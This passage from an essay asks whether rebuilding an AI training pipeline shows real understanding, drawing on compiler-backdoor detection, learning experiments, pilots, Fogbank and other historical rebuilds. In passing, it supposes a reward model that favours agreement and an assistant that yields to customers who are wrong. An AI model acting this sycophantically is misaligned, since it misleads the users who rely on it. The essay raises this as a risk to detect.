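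Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect such a flaw, using an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It relies on a second compiler with a separate history. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its source code and T the second compiler, and write c(s, X) for the binary that results from compiling s with X. The first step is to compile s with T. The product, c(s, T), will usually differ from A as a file, because a different compiler made it, but if s is an honest account of A, the two should behave in the same way. The second step is to use c(s, T) to compile s again. If all is well,

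c(s, c(s, T)) = A

and the two files should match bit for bit. Nobody runs A during these two steps, so a flaw in A cannot affect the result. T may have flaws of its own, provided they don't alter the result in the same way.

Before this, Wheeler has the suspect compiler compile its own source, to confirm it can reproduce itself. He warns that success "does not prove the absence of malice." This is the step most like a rebuild test, in which a team follows the original recipe with the original tools and gets the original result. The evidence against a hidden flaw comes from the comparison with an independent compiler.

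Wheeler, who also wrote his doctoral dissertation on the method (*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, 2009), points out that a match shows only that the source and the binary correspond. The source may still contain errors or malicious code, so someone has to examine it in the usual ways.

In the engineers' pipeline, a supplied reward model that slightly favours agreement could, like the old compiler, pass that tendency on to every faithful rebuild. A rough counterpart to Wheeler's check would be to train a second assistant with a reward model based on different people's preferences and compare the two assistants.

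The comparison would be much weaker than Wheeler's, however. He can check whether two files are identical, and he warns that once they differ, it is extremely difficult to show that the differences are harmless if an adversary may be involved. Two training runs rarely produce identical weights, so the judges would have to compare how the assistants behave, and they could find only the differences they thought to look for.

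### Which misunderstandings would make a team fail

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why short exams can work despite the problem of copying. There are countless possible ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people make only a few of these mistakes, and they make them consistently. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore separate people who understand from people who don't.

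They make this exact by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that test-takers might actually hold. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F and f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*.

A test built on such a set is valid because everyone who misunderstands the concept will get at least one question wrong. If test takers can misunderstand the concept and still answer every question correctly, a perfect score is weak evidence that they understand it.

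Mancoridis and colleagues used this argument against giving human exams to language models. Seven models, all since superseded, defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. A person who could give that explanation would be unlikely to make that mistake, so the exam's designers had no reason to guard against it.

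A rebuild test can miss misunderstandings even though the people taking it are human. The steps of a training pipeline weren't chosen to expose people's mistakes, as exam questions are, and a team with the original code can carry out many of them without relying on any belief about why they work. The table lists four mistaken beliefs that one of the engineers might hold and shows whether each would cause a failure if no colleague corrected it.

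| Mistaken belief | With the full repository | With a written specification only |
|---|---|---|
| The training formula should add the drift penalty, not subtract it | Passes by running the original line | Probably fails, because training now rewards drift |
| The value of β hardly matters | Passes with the supplied 0.05 | Probably fails, unless the first guess is lucky or there is time to try several |
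| The right β does not depend on the scale of the rewards | Passes | Can pass, as long as the scale stays the same |
| The assistant will never give in to a customer who is wrong | Passes | Passes, unless the evaluations check for it |

The specification catches the first two mistakes because the engineer has to act on the belief. It can miss the third because the test doesn't change the scale of the rewards, though organisers could change it on purpose. The fourth is a failure of behavioural understanding, which writing the code without help doesn't expose.

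This also explains where the pass rate for teams without design understanding comes from. It is an average over the ways of misunderstanding, weighted by how common each one is:

P(pass | not U) = Σ P(f | not U) × P(pass | f)

where each f is now a mistaken view of the pipeline's design. With the full repository, P(pass | f) is high for nearly every f, so a figure like 80% is easy to believe. With the specification, the invented 10% is reasonable only if most teams that misunderstand the design make mistakes like the first two in the table. If most of them instead know the usual value of β but not what it depends on, many would pass, and the 86% would be far too high.

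## Experiments with people who make things without knowing why they work

An engineer who thinks that β, the strength of the drift penalty, hardly matters can still pass a rebuild test if somebody gives him the right value. Nobody has published an experiment that measures how often this happens with teams that rebuild AI systems. But researchers have studied people who build wheels, make bows, run simulated factories and fly airliners, and have checked what those people understand separately from how well they do the task.

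### A wheel that got faster

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in which students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels. A student chose the positions on a computer, an experimenter moved the weights to match, and the student watched the wheel roll and saw its speed.

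The speed depends partly on the wheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in spin. A weight twice as far from the axle adds four times as much inertia, so it helps to keep the weights close in. The speed also depends on the centre of mass. If the top and downhill weights sit further out than the other two, gravity gives the wheel a better start. But moving weights outwards adds inertia, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two effects.

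Each student had five tries and belonged to a chain of five students. Every student after the first could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned more if the next person did well, which gave them a reason to leave a good wheel behind. After the five tries, they took a test of understanding. For each of ten pairs of wheels, they had to say which wheel would be faster, which is much like answering Woodward's what-if questions.

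Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to about 25. The gain closed over 70% of the gap to the fastest possible wheel, which would travel at about 154 metres per hour. Test scores did not rise, averaging 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

If the pass mark had been a wheel speed of more than 140 metres per hour, the average fifth student would have passed and the average first student would have failed, although the two understood wheels about equally well. The fifth student had the advantage of starting with a good wheel. Engineers have the same advantage when they receive a configuration file with their company's tuned settings.

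Derex's team ran another 14 chains in which students also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Test scores again barely changed along the chains, although the last students scored slightly higher if they had inherited a theory.

Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia only, 17 one about the centre of mass only, 18 an irrelevant one, and six one that covered both principles.

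These theories narrowed what people tried. Students who inherited an inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. On the test, they did better than students without a theory on questions about inertia, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps having one theory stopped students looking for another. They may also have lacked experience, since someone who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. The second explanation has some support, because students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge.

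A company's documents could have a similar effect on a rebuild. If the notes describe β only as a guard against drift, the five engineers may try several values of β without changing the scale of the rewards, and so never discover that the right β depends on that scale.

### How much the wheel builders understood

Commenting on the experiment, the anthropologist Olivier Morin said that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The scores support him. Each question had three possible answers (one wheel, the other wheel, or no difference), so guessing every time would give an average score of 3.3. A score of 4.6 is about what a student would get by knowing two answers and guessing the other eight. The students also concentrated on sensible wheels instead of trying positions at random, so they had some useful intuitions from the start.

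The flat scores also do not rule out learning along the chain. The estimated change was −0.04 points per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25. At the top of that interval, scores would rise by one point out of ten over the four steps from the first student to the fifth.

François Osiurak's group in Lyon suspected that the test had hidden some learning. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's account of its replication, points out that "no difference" was never the correct answer. Students may have assumed that the three answers were correct about equally often, and so chosen "no difference" for about a third of the pairs. This would have lost them about three points however much they knew.

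The Lyon group built its own copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions, without the "no difference" option. It also tested a control group that had never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose as the wheels got faster.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) highlight another result from Lyon. People who worked on the wheel without inheriting anything came to understand it better, while people who did not work on it had a weaker grasp of the principles. This is some evidence that rebuilding can create the understanding a rebuild test is meant to detect, as Naur's view of programming implies.

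Högberg and colleagues ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg. They measured understanding with the ten pairs of wheels and with a score from 0 to 4 for the theory each participant wrote. Participants who built faster wheels tended to write better theories, but neither building faster wheels nor writing better theories was associated with doing better on the pairs.

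Högberg and colleagues conclude that the pairs were a poor test, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare them. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the builders had learned nothing, but it also raises a problem for the rebuild test. Someone who approves an AI-written change has to judge a design she did not make, which is more like comparing two wheels than building one. If skill at building does not carry over to comparing, passing a rebuild test is weak evidence that she can do this part of her job.

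The written theories are not a perfect measure either. Participants in Gothenburg read the previous person's theory before writing their own, so a good theory late in a chain may be partly copied. The theories' average quality rose over the first four generations and then fell in the fifth. Högberg and colleagues attribute the fall to lower motivation, since the fifth participants knew that nobody would use what they wrote.

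Even so, people who reason well about physical objects seem to make better ones. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* (Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues, 2025) cites several chain experiments in which this skill was a key predictor of performance. If the same is true of engineers, passing a rebuild test is at least some evidence of understanding.

### Improvement with nothing to understand

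A later experiment avoided the argument over tests by varying whether there was anything to understand. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex recruited 900 people online and again put them in chains of five. One group adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group saw only four sliders and a payoff, but the payoffs followed the same pattern as the wheel's. A third group also had sliders, but the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random, so finding one good setting gave no clue to where another might be. A chain in this group could improve only if someone found a good setting by luck and passed it on.

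Payoffs rose along the chains even with the shuffled sliders. In the first of two experiments, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, where a single try could earn at most 40 pence. The participants improved a device that nobody could have understood, because it had no principles to learn.

People did better when there was a pattern to find. Those whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned roughly 11 pence more per try than those with shuffled sliders. Part of this gap was luck. Many people began by setting all four sliders to the same position, and these balanced settings happened to pay well, averaging 22.6 pence, compared with 8.4 for other settings. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which balanced settings had no such advantage, and the gap shrank to about 4 pence. People who knew that the sliders controlled a wheel did not earn more in either experiment.

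In the second experiment, the benefit came mainly in the first three generations. Saral and colleagues explain that a rough idea of what matters helps someone who is far from a good solution. It helps less with small improvements to an already good design, because these depend on details the rough idea leaves out.

This is another reason to be careful about what a rebuild team receives. A rough understanding makes the least difference to the result when the team starts from tuned settings. Engineers who have only a two-page description start much further from a tuned system, so those who understand the pipeline should do noticeably better than those who don't.

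### Bow makers

Students using an unfamiliar wheel don't represent experts well. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied far more experienced people, the bow makers of the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys as young as three begin making their own by copying their elders. The Hadza get most of their meat by hunting with bows.

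Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One question was whether the arrow would go faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw. Another was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. A greater brace height normally slows the arrow, because the string pushes it over a shorter distance.

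The researchers compared the Hadza bow makers' answers with what engineers and experimenters have found about bows. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and nobody stood out as especially knowledgeable.

Every one of these men could have passed a rebuild test for a bow. They still had gaps in their knowledge, despite their experience and the importance of hunting, probably because those gaps did them little harm. A bow maker who sticks to the customary design doesn't need to know what would happen if he changed it. But an AI company changes its stack constantly, so it will probably run into the trade-offs that its engineers don't know about.

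The interviews do not show that the bow makers lacked all causal knowledge. Harris said causal knowledge was more likely to contribute to some features of Hadza bows and arrows than to others, and warned against treating inherited custom and individual reasoning as rival explanations. Interviews can also miss practical knowledge that a craftsman uses in his work but cannot easily apply to a hypothetical question.

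### Skill without explanation

The psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent examined this last difficulty in 1984, in experiments on how well people could control a simulated system and how well they could answer questions about it. In one task, participants ran a sugar factory on a computer. They chose the number of workers in each round and tried to keep output at a target level. The rule, which they did not see, was

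output = 2 × workers − previous output + a small random amount

with workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons. Because the previous output matters, the same decision can have different results. Ignoring the random amount, 800 workers produce 9,000 tons if the last round produced 7,000, but only 7,000 tons if it produced 9,000.

Practice made participants better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions while making them. Talking without instruction did not help.

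Someone can learn to run the factory by remembering which staffing levels worked in which situations, without working out the rule. An experienced engineer might get good results from a training run in much the same way. She would pass the rebuild test but might not know what to do in a situation unlike any she remembered.

However, the result for instruction supports the rebuild test because it shows that people can learn to answer questions about a system without getting better at running it.

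Airline pilots are a closer match for the staff who oversee AI, because much of their work is supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew with various automatic systems switched on or off, while the researchers graded their flying and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about.

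The pilots still flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. But when they flew the arrival without either system, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

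Pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, pilots who steered by hand but left the flight director and automatic throttle on missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. With those systems off as well, they missed two of 32. Casner and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with speed during the arrival, and suspected that the cause was the automatic throttle or the pilots' understanding of how it behaved without the autopilot.

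The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of flying: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising when an instrument had failed. To test whether pilots could recognise a failure, the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three faults. In two, an instrument on the pilot's side gave a false reading while the matching instruments elsewhere in the cockpit were correct. In the third, all the airspeed readings were wrong.

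Pilots' performance on these mental tasks was associated with how often their thoughts drifted from the flight when the automation was on. On average, they were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director.

The skills that suffered are the ones an overseer most needs. If engineers' skills fade in the same order, a company could continue to pass rebuild tests after its staff had become poor at noticing faults. But engineers' skills may well not follow that order. Steering an aircraft depends on trained movements, which people retain well, whereas rebuilding a training pipeline is mostly mental work, and the skill might fade as fast as the ability to spot a fault. The study was also small, and it compared different skills at one time without following the pilots for years.

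### Learning with and without AI

In Anthropic's randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin studied 52 developers who resemble a rebuild team even more closely. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who learned the new library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz that everyone took without AI. They also did not finish the task significantly faster.

The gap in quiz scores was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the average developer who had access to AI would score lower than about 77% of those who had worked without it.

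Developers who asked the AI for explanations did better, but their results are harder to interpret. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify the different ways developers worked with the AI, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the developers chose among these themselves. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, so the trial cannot show that asking for explanations protected them.

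*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes trials with other kinds of learners, which had mixed results:

- Fan and colleagues gave some of 117 participants help from ChatGPT. Their essays improved significantly, but there was no detectable difference in how much they learned.
- Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 participants in total. AI help improved their immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions and not for hints.
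- Contractor and Reyes found a benefit. Among 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was gone.

The essay trial shows most clearly that people can produce better work without knowing more. A rebuild test guards against this problem by forbidding AI help, so these trials support the test more than they undermine it. But they do not show that everyone who finishes a task without AI understands it.

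### From a wheel to a training run

Improving the wheel is a small search problem with fast feedback. Each test roll took under a minute, and a bad wheel cost a student only a little money. A training run for a leading AI model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a team cannot practically run 25 of them just to see which works best. If a team had one attempt at full scale and only a written description to work from, passing the rebuild test would be much better evidence of understanding than building a fast wheel.

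A stack also has many more ways to go wrong. Suppose a pipeline depends on ten independent choices, and a team without design understanding has an even chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. But if the configuration file supplies nine of the ten, the chance rises to one in two. So a stack's complexity makes the test harder to pass by luck only to the extent that the team makes the choices itself.

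People can also succeed by trial and error when there are many possible designs. Each chain in Lille tried at most 25 of the 20,736 possible wheels (about 0.1%), and the average chain still came fairly close to the best. The students could do this because they started from wheels that already worked, and small changes to a wheel usually have small effects on its speed. Many settings in a training pipeline behave similarly. Developers also do much of their tuning on small models, where a run may take hours. A rebuild test with a small model, such as the five engineers' billion-weight assistant, would restore some of the fast feedback that made the wheel easy to improve.

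Expert engineers have advantages that the students in Lille lacked. They know the theory behind their work, can look things up, and can correct one another's mistakes. For example, a colleague who knows why β matters can correct an engineer who thinks it doesn't. The students worked alone and could pass on only two wheels and, at most, a few lines of text to the next student. Engineers therefore probably understand more of what they build than the students did, but the bow makers and pilots suggest that experience doesn't fill every gap.

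All these experiments measured how well people understood how a thing works or how to control it, which is closest to design understanding. Only the wheel's speed mattered, and the students saw it after every try. An assistant, however, can have bad habits that do not show in its score.

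## Historical rebuilds: a warhead material, a bomber, a rocket engine and a minimal cell

A wheel with four weights is much simpler than an AI stack. Governments and laboratories have rebuilt things far more complicated than the wheel, and some kept records of what went wrong. They wanted a working product and weren't trying to test anyone's understanding, but a working product is also the usual standard for passing a rebuild test.

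### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that the United States made in the 1980s for some of its nuclear warheads. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76 warhead. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

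NNSA considered a substitute that would have been cheaper and easier to make. It stayed with Fogbank partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA's own review of an earlier refurbishment lists "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had a proven test record, and computer models could not yet show that the substitute would behave the same way.

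Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant, which opened about a year late. In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue did not solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 but was not ready until September 2008.

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that the original purification had left behind some of an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure. A later stage of production relied on that change, but nobody had documented it, tested for it or controlled it. The modern cleaning method removed more of the impurity. Once the engineers knew this, they worked out how much of it the material needed, added it in a separate step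 and monitored the amount.

The original makers had therefore met the standard for years without knowing one of the reasons their process worked. The two teams seem to have been equally ignorant about the impurity, and their results differed because of the cleaning. But an observer in the 1980s who saw the plant producing good material would naturally have concluded that the staff understood it, and an observer in 2007 would have concluded that the new team knew less than the old one.

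This makes it hard to say what NNSA had lost. GAO reported that the agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA denied this in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never lost the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of starting a new production line, though it accepted that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder. Both accounts may be partly right. The people and most of the records had gone, but probably nobody had ever known or recorded the most important fact.

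The sociologist Harry Collins describes something similar in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), a study of measurements by Russian physicists that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat. One of the kinds of knowledge he says written accounts leave out is unrecognised knowledge, where someone does a thing in a way that matters without realising that it matters. A visitor to the laboratory may pick up the habit without either person noticing that it is important. Retired Fogbank staff could have passed on the secret in this way only if they had also brought back the old method of purification.

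According to GAO, solving Fogbank's production problems took $22 million of the $69 million often quoted as the price of relearning how to make it. Another $23 million went to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. NNSA's own assessment is that the new Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than" the original. The new makers certainly had better control than the first ones, because they could set the amount of an ingredient that their predecessors had left to chance.

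Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, used the story to warn software developers that even a major investment in documentation cannot catch everything. Something similar could happen to the five engineers rebuilding the customer-service assistant. Suppose the company's old data-cleaning script failed to remove thousands of misspelled questions, and the assistant learned from them to cope with typing errors. If the engineers wrote a better script that removed those questions, the rebuilt assistant would be worse. If they ran the old script, they would pass the test without finding out that the assistant had learned from the misspelled questions.

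### The Tu-4 bomber

Soviet engineers had more to work from than NNSA's engineers did, because they had the finished product. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok, and the Soviet Union kept them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, several manuals were still on board. In June 1945, Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to build an exact copy, later named the Tu-4. Tupolev's team took one aircraft apart, kept another on the ground for reference and flight-tested the third.

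The team measured, photographed, weighed and described every piece, then assigned it to a group that had to reproduce it. The project involved more than 100,000 components and over 900 factories, institutes and other organisations. A thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings, according to a history quoted in Bayou Renaissance Man's *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014).

Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others and slow everything down. The staff also kept to the original because they feared that somebody might report any change to the police.

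Even so, an exact copy was impossible. The B-29's skin was aluminium sheet a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills worked in metric sizes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), engineers had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be before choosing between slightly thicker and slightly thinner Soviet sheet. They could not always choose the thicker, safer sheet because it added weight. They kept the aircraft within one per cent of its intended weight. They also had to find out what the American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were made of, and they fitted Soviet engines and guns.

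Popular accounts give a different version, in which terrified workers copied even the original's defects. Hackaday's *Stolen Tech The Soviet Superfortress* (2016), for example, states as fact that the copy included a repair patch from the dismantled B-29. *Carbon Copy Bomber* does not mention a patch, and describes engineers changing the design wherever their materials required it. Much of what historians know about the project comes from the memoirs of Leonid Kerber, who worked alongside Tupolev, although CBS News reported that the Smithsonian's investigation also drew on newly declassified documents. The patch story may still be true, but it is safer to treat it as legend.

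If a riveter did copy a useless patch, that wouldn't show that the whole project was mindless, because an engineer in the same factory could have recalculated the strength of a wing panel. In a project this large, we can tell very little from a pass about what any one person understood.

Tupolev's bureau understood aircraft design well before it began copying the B-29. It had been developing its own long-range bomber, which Tupolev thought could surpass the B-29, and he considered the copying foolhardy. Someone who knew this would have learned little from the copy's success about how well the bureau understood aircraft. Soviet industry did lack experience with particular technologies, such as the B-29's remote-controlled guns.

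The Tu-4's first public display shows how little an outsider can learn from a perfect copy. Three Tu-4s flew over Moscow in August 1947, and Western observers at first believed, or hoped, that they were the three captured B-29s. A fourth aircraft changed their minds: the Tu-70, a passenger version that no American factory had made. Tupolev's team had flown it in November 1946, six months before the bomber. The Tu-70 was also better evidence than the bomber that the team understood the design, because the team had been given no airliner to copy.

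*Carbon Copy Bomber* credits the project with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry, from the design bureaus to the smallest parts supplier. That is plausible, given how many new materials and methods the factories had to master. It's less clear how much of this came from copying, because the industry might have learned just as much if Stalin had put the same money and pressure behind Tupolev's own bomber.

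### The F-1 rocket engine

The F-1 engine powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. *Blast from the Past*, an article on Space.com, reports that 65 F-1 engines flew between 1967 and 1973. About 40 years later, NASA engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, wanted to understand the engine again while the agency was considering designs for a new heavy rocket.

NASA still had the design documents, but they were not enough. In a 2013 feature for Ars Technica, Lee Hutchinson explained that workers had built each F-1 by hand, and that each engine had quirks that nobody had written down. The 1960s engineers had also arrived at much of the design by testing and changing parts until they were good enough. A drawing of the final part would not show which earlier versions had failed or why they failed.

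Two engineers, Nick Case and Erin Betts, found a better source, according to The Gipster (2013), which reposted the feature. NASA had kept a flight-ready F-1 in storage since removing it from the rocket for the cancelled Apollo 19 mission. Case and Betts requisitioned it, and a group of mostly young engineers took it apart, learning about the fuel as well as the engine. The F-1 burned kerosene, whereas most of NASA's experts knew engines that burned hydrogen (Seed Daily, *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F1 Engine Gas Generator*).

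The team then refurbished the gas generator, a small burner whose exhaust drives the engine's fuel pumps. NASA's *Saturn V F-1 Gas Generator Hot-fire Test* records that it ran for 20 seconds on 10 January 2013, as part of a series of ten planned tests. NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* says that modern instruments captured data that nobody had recorded in the 1960s, in a digital form engineers could use in computer models. The new team therefore learned some things about the burner's performance that its makers had never measured.

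The firing was a weak rebuild test because the team restored an old component instead of manufacturing a new one. It showed that the part still worked and that the engineers could reassemble it and run it safely, but not whether they could have built an F-1. A failure would have been just as hard to interpret, since a seal might have deteriorated after four decades in storage. The nearest equivalent for the five engineers would be to receive the trained assistant and get it running on new machines.

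The engineers still learned a lot from the project, mostly by dismantling the engine and measuring it. This suggests that people can recover a good deal of lost understanding without building a replacement.

### The minimal cell

The biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute who wrote Feynman's line into the DNA of a synthetic cell later created a cell that they could not fully explain. Their first synthetic cell, announced in 2010, had a laboratory-made copy of a bacterium's genome, with 901 genes. They then tried to find the smallest set of genes that would let such a cell live and grow in the laboratory. Hutchison and colleagues described the result in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016).

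The researchers first designed a small genome from what biologists already knew and limited data on which genes the bacterium could do without. To test the design, they divided it into eight segments and combined each one with the other seven-eighths of the full genome. Only one of the eight combinations produced living cells.

The team then collected better data by inserting short pieces of DNA at random places in the genome. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in, so if the cell survives, it can probably do without that gene. This time the researchers also looked at how well the survivors grew, and found "quasi-essential" genes, which a cell could live without but needed in order to grow well. The first design had left out many of these genes.

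Pairs of genes that do the same job caused another problem. A cell survives the loss of either gene, so a test that disables one at a time makes both look unnecessary, but removing both kills the cell. An engineer could break a training pipeline in the same way by deleting two data filters because tests of each filter alone had shown that the pipeline ran well without it.

After three rounds of design, construction and testing, the team had a living cell with 473 genes. Nobody knew the biological function of 149 of them (31.5%). For some of these, the researchers could guess at a general type of activity, such as moving something across the cell membrane, but did not know what the gene's product moved. For others, they had no idea what the gene did.

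By most standards, the team had passed a very hard rebuild test by making a genome from chemicals and using it to produce a living cell. The team could also answer some of Woodward's what-if questions, because it knew that removing certain genes would kill the cell or slow its growth. But for nearly a third of the genes, it could not explain why removing them had that effect.

The failure of the first design was more informative than the eventual success because it showed that biologists knew too little to design a simple cell, although their knowledge had seemed good enough. If the team had instead deleted genes one at a time from the full genome until 473 remained, it might have made a similar cell without learning how poor its predictions were.

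The cell grew and reproduced, but individual cells also had strikingly irregular shapes, which the standard of success did not cover. Pelletier and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell*, found that putting back 19 genes restored a normal appearance, and that seven of the 19 were needed together. Two of the seven were well-known cell-division genes, while the functions of the other five were partly or wholly unknown.

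Researchers have since explained many of the genes whose function was unknown. Bianchi and colleagues (2022) reported that about 90 of the 452 protein-coding genes in the slightly larger cell with the restored genes had no clear function. After six years of work, researchers still could not explain about a fifth of the proteins in a cell that people had built and whose full DNA sequence they knew.

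### When copying is enough

The cases differ mainly in how much had changed since someone last made the thing successfully. The quality of the product depends on the steps that the makers recorded and on everything else that affects the result, such as tools, raw materials and unnoticed habits. The original makers knew that the recorded steps gave a good product under the conditions they happened to work in. Anyone who repeats those steps under the same conditions will get the same result, even without knowing anything about how the steps or conditions affect quality.

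When conditions change to c₁, a copier needs design understanding to tell whether the result f(s, c₁) is still good and, if it isn't, which new steps would make up for the difference.

The Fogbank engineers changed the conditions without realising that the change mattered. Tupolev's engineers knew their aluminium was different and knew enough about structural strength to compensate. NASA's team avoided most of the problem by using the original component. The biologists deliberately changed the steps by removing genes, and soon reached the limits of what they knew.

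A failure under new conditions shows that a team's understanding has a gap, but not how large the gap is. The Fogbank team was missing one fact and may have understood the rest of the process very well.

Copying is easier with software than it was in any of these cases, because a company can preserve c₀ almost perfectly in a container. The five engineers could repeat an old training run in that container for years. They would discover the gaps in their knowledge when the company moved to new chips, bought data from a different supplier or trained a larger model.

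### Learning from the attempt

Naur's view of programming and the wheel experiment in Lyon both suggested that people come to understand a thing by building it. The historical cases support this, but the learning seems to have come mostly from failure. The first makers of Fogbank produced it for years without discovering what the impurity did, and their successors found out because their own batches didn't work. The biologists recognised the importance of quasi-essential genes while trying to find out why their first design had failed. Workers in the Soviet factories had to do calculations when a part didn't fit Soviet materials; otherwise they only had to measure it accurately.

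A team may therefore learn very little from a smooth rebuild. If the five engineers receive every file and pass on the first attempt, they may know no more about their pipeline than before. They will probably know much more if they fail four times and find the cause each time, and an observer would learn more from the record of those failures than from the final pass.

These four cases probably make rebuilding look easier than it is. All four projects had sponsors who kept paying after things went wrong, and people write fewer articles about abandoned rebuilds. A team with a fixed budget and a deadline might settle for the first fix that works without looking for the cause.

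The understanding also does not last by itself. The engineers who developed the F-1 learned about it thoroughly by building parts, watching them fail and building them again. Forty years later, although NASA had their drawings, its young engineers still had to take an engine apart to understand it.

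## Machine-learning results reproduced before they were explained

Machine learning has cases like Fogbank, and they are easier to study because researchers publish their methods and others repeat them. A technique can work for thousands of people even though the accepted explanation is wrong or nobody has explained it.

### Batch normalisation

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer works on the numbers that the previous layer produces. Training adjusts all the layers at once, so each layer's input keeps shifting as the layers before it change. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers. Training software handles examples in small batches. For each number x that a layer produces, the method takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch and replaces x with

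(x − μ) / σ

The new values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network then usually multiplies each value by one learned number and adds another, so that the rescaling doesn't limit what the network can compute.

Networks with batch normalisation trained faster and more reliably. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the constant change in each layer's inputs. Most people accepted this explanation. By 2018, most deep networks used batch normalisation by default, and more than 6,000 papers had cited Ioffe and Szegedy's paper.

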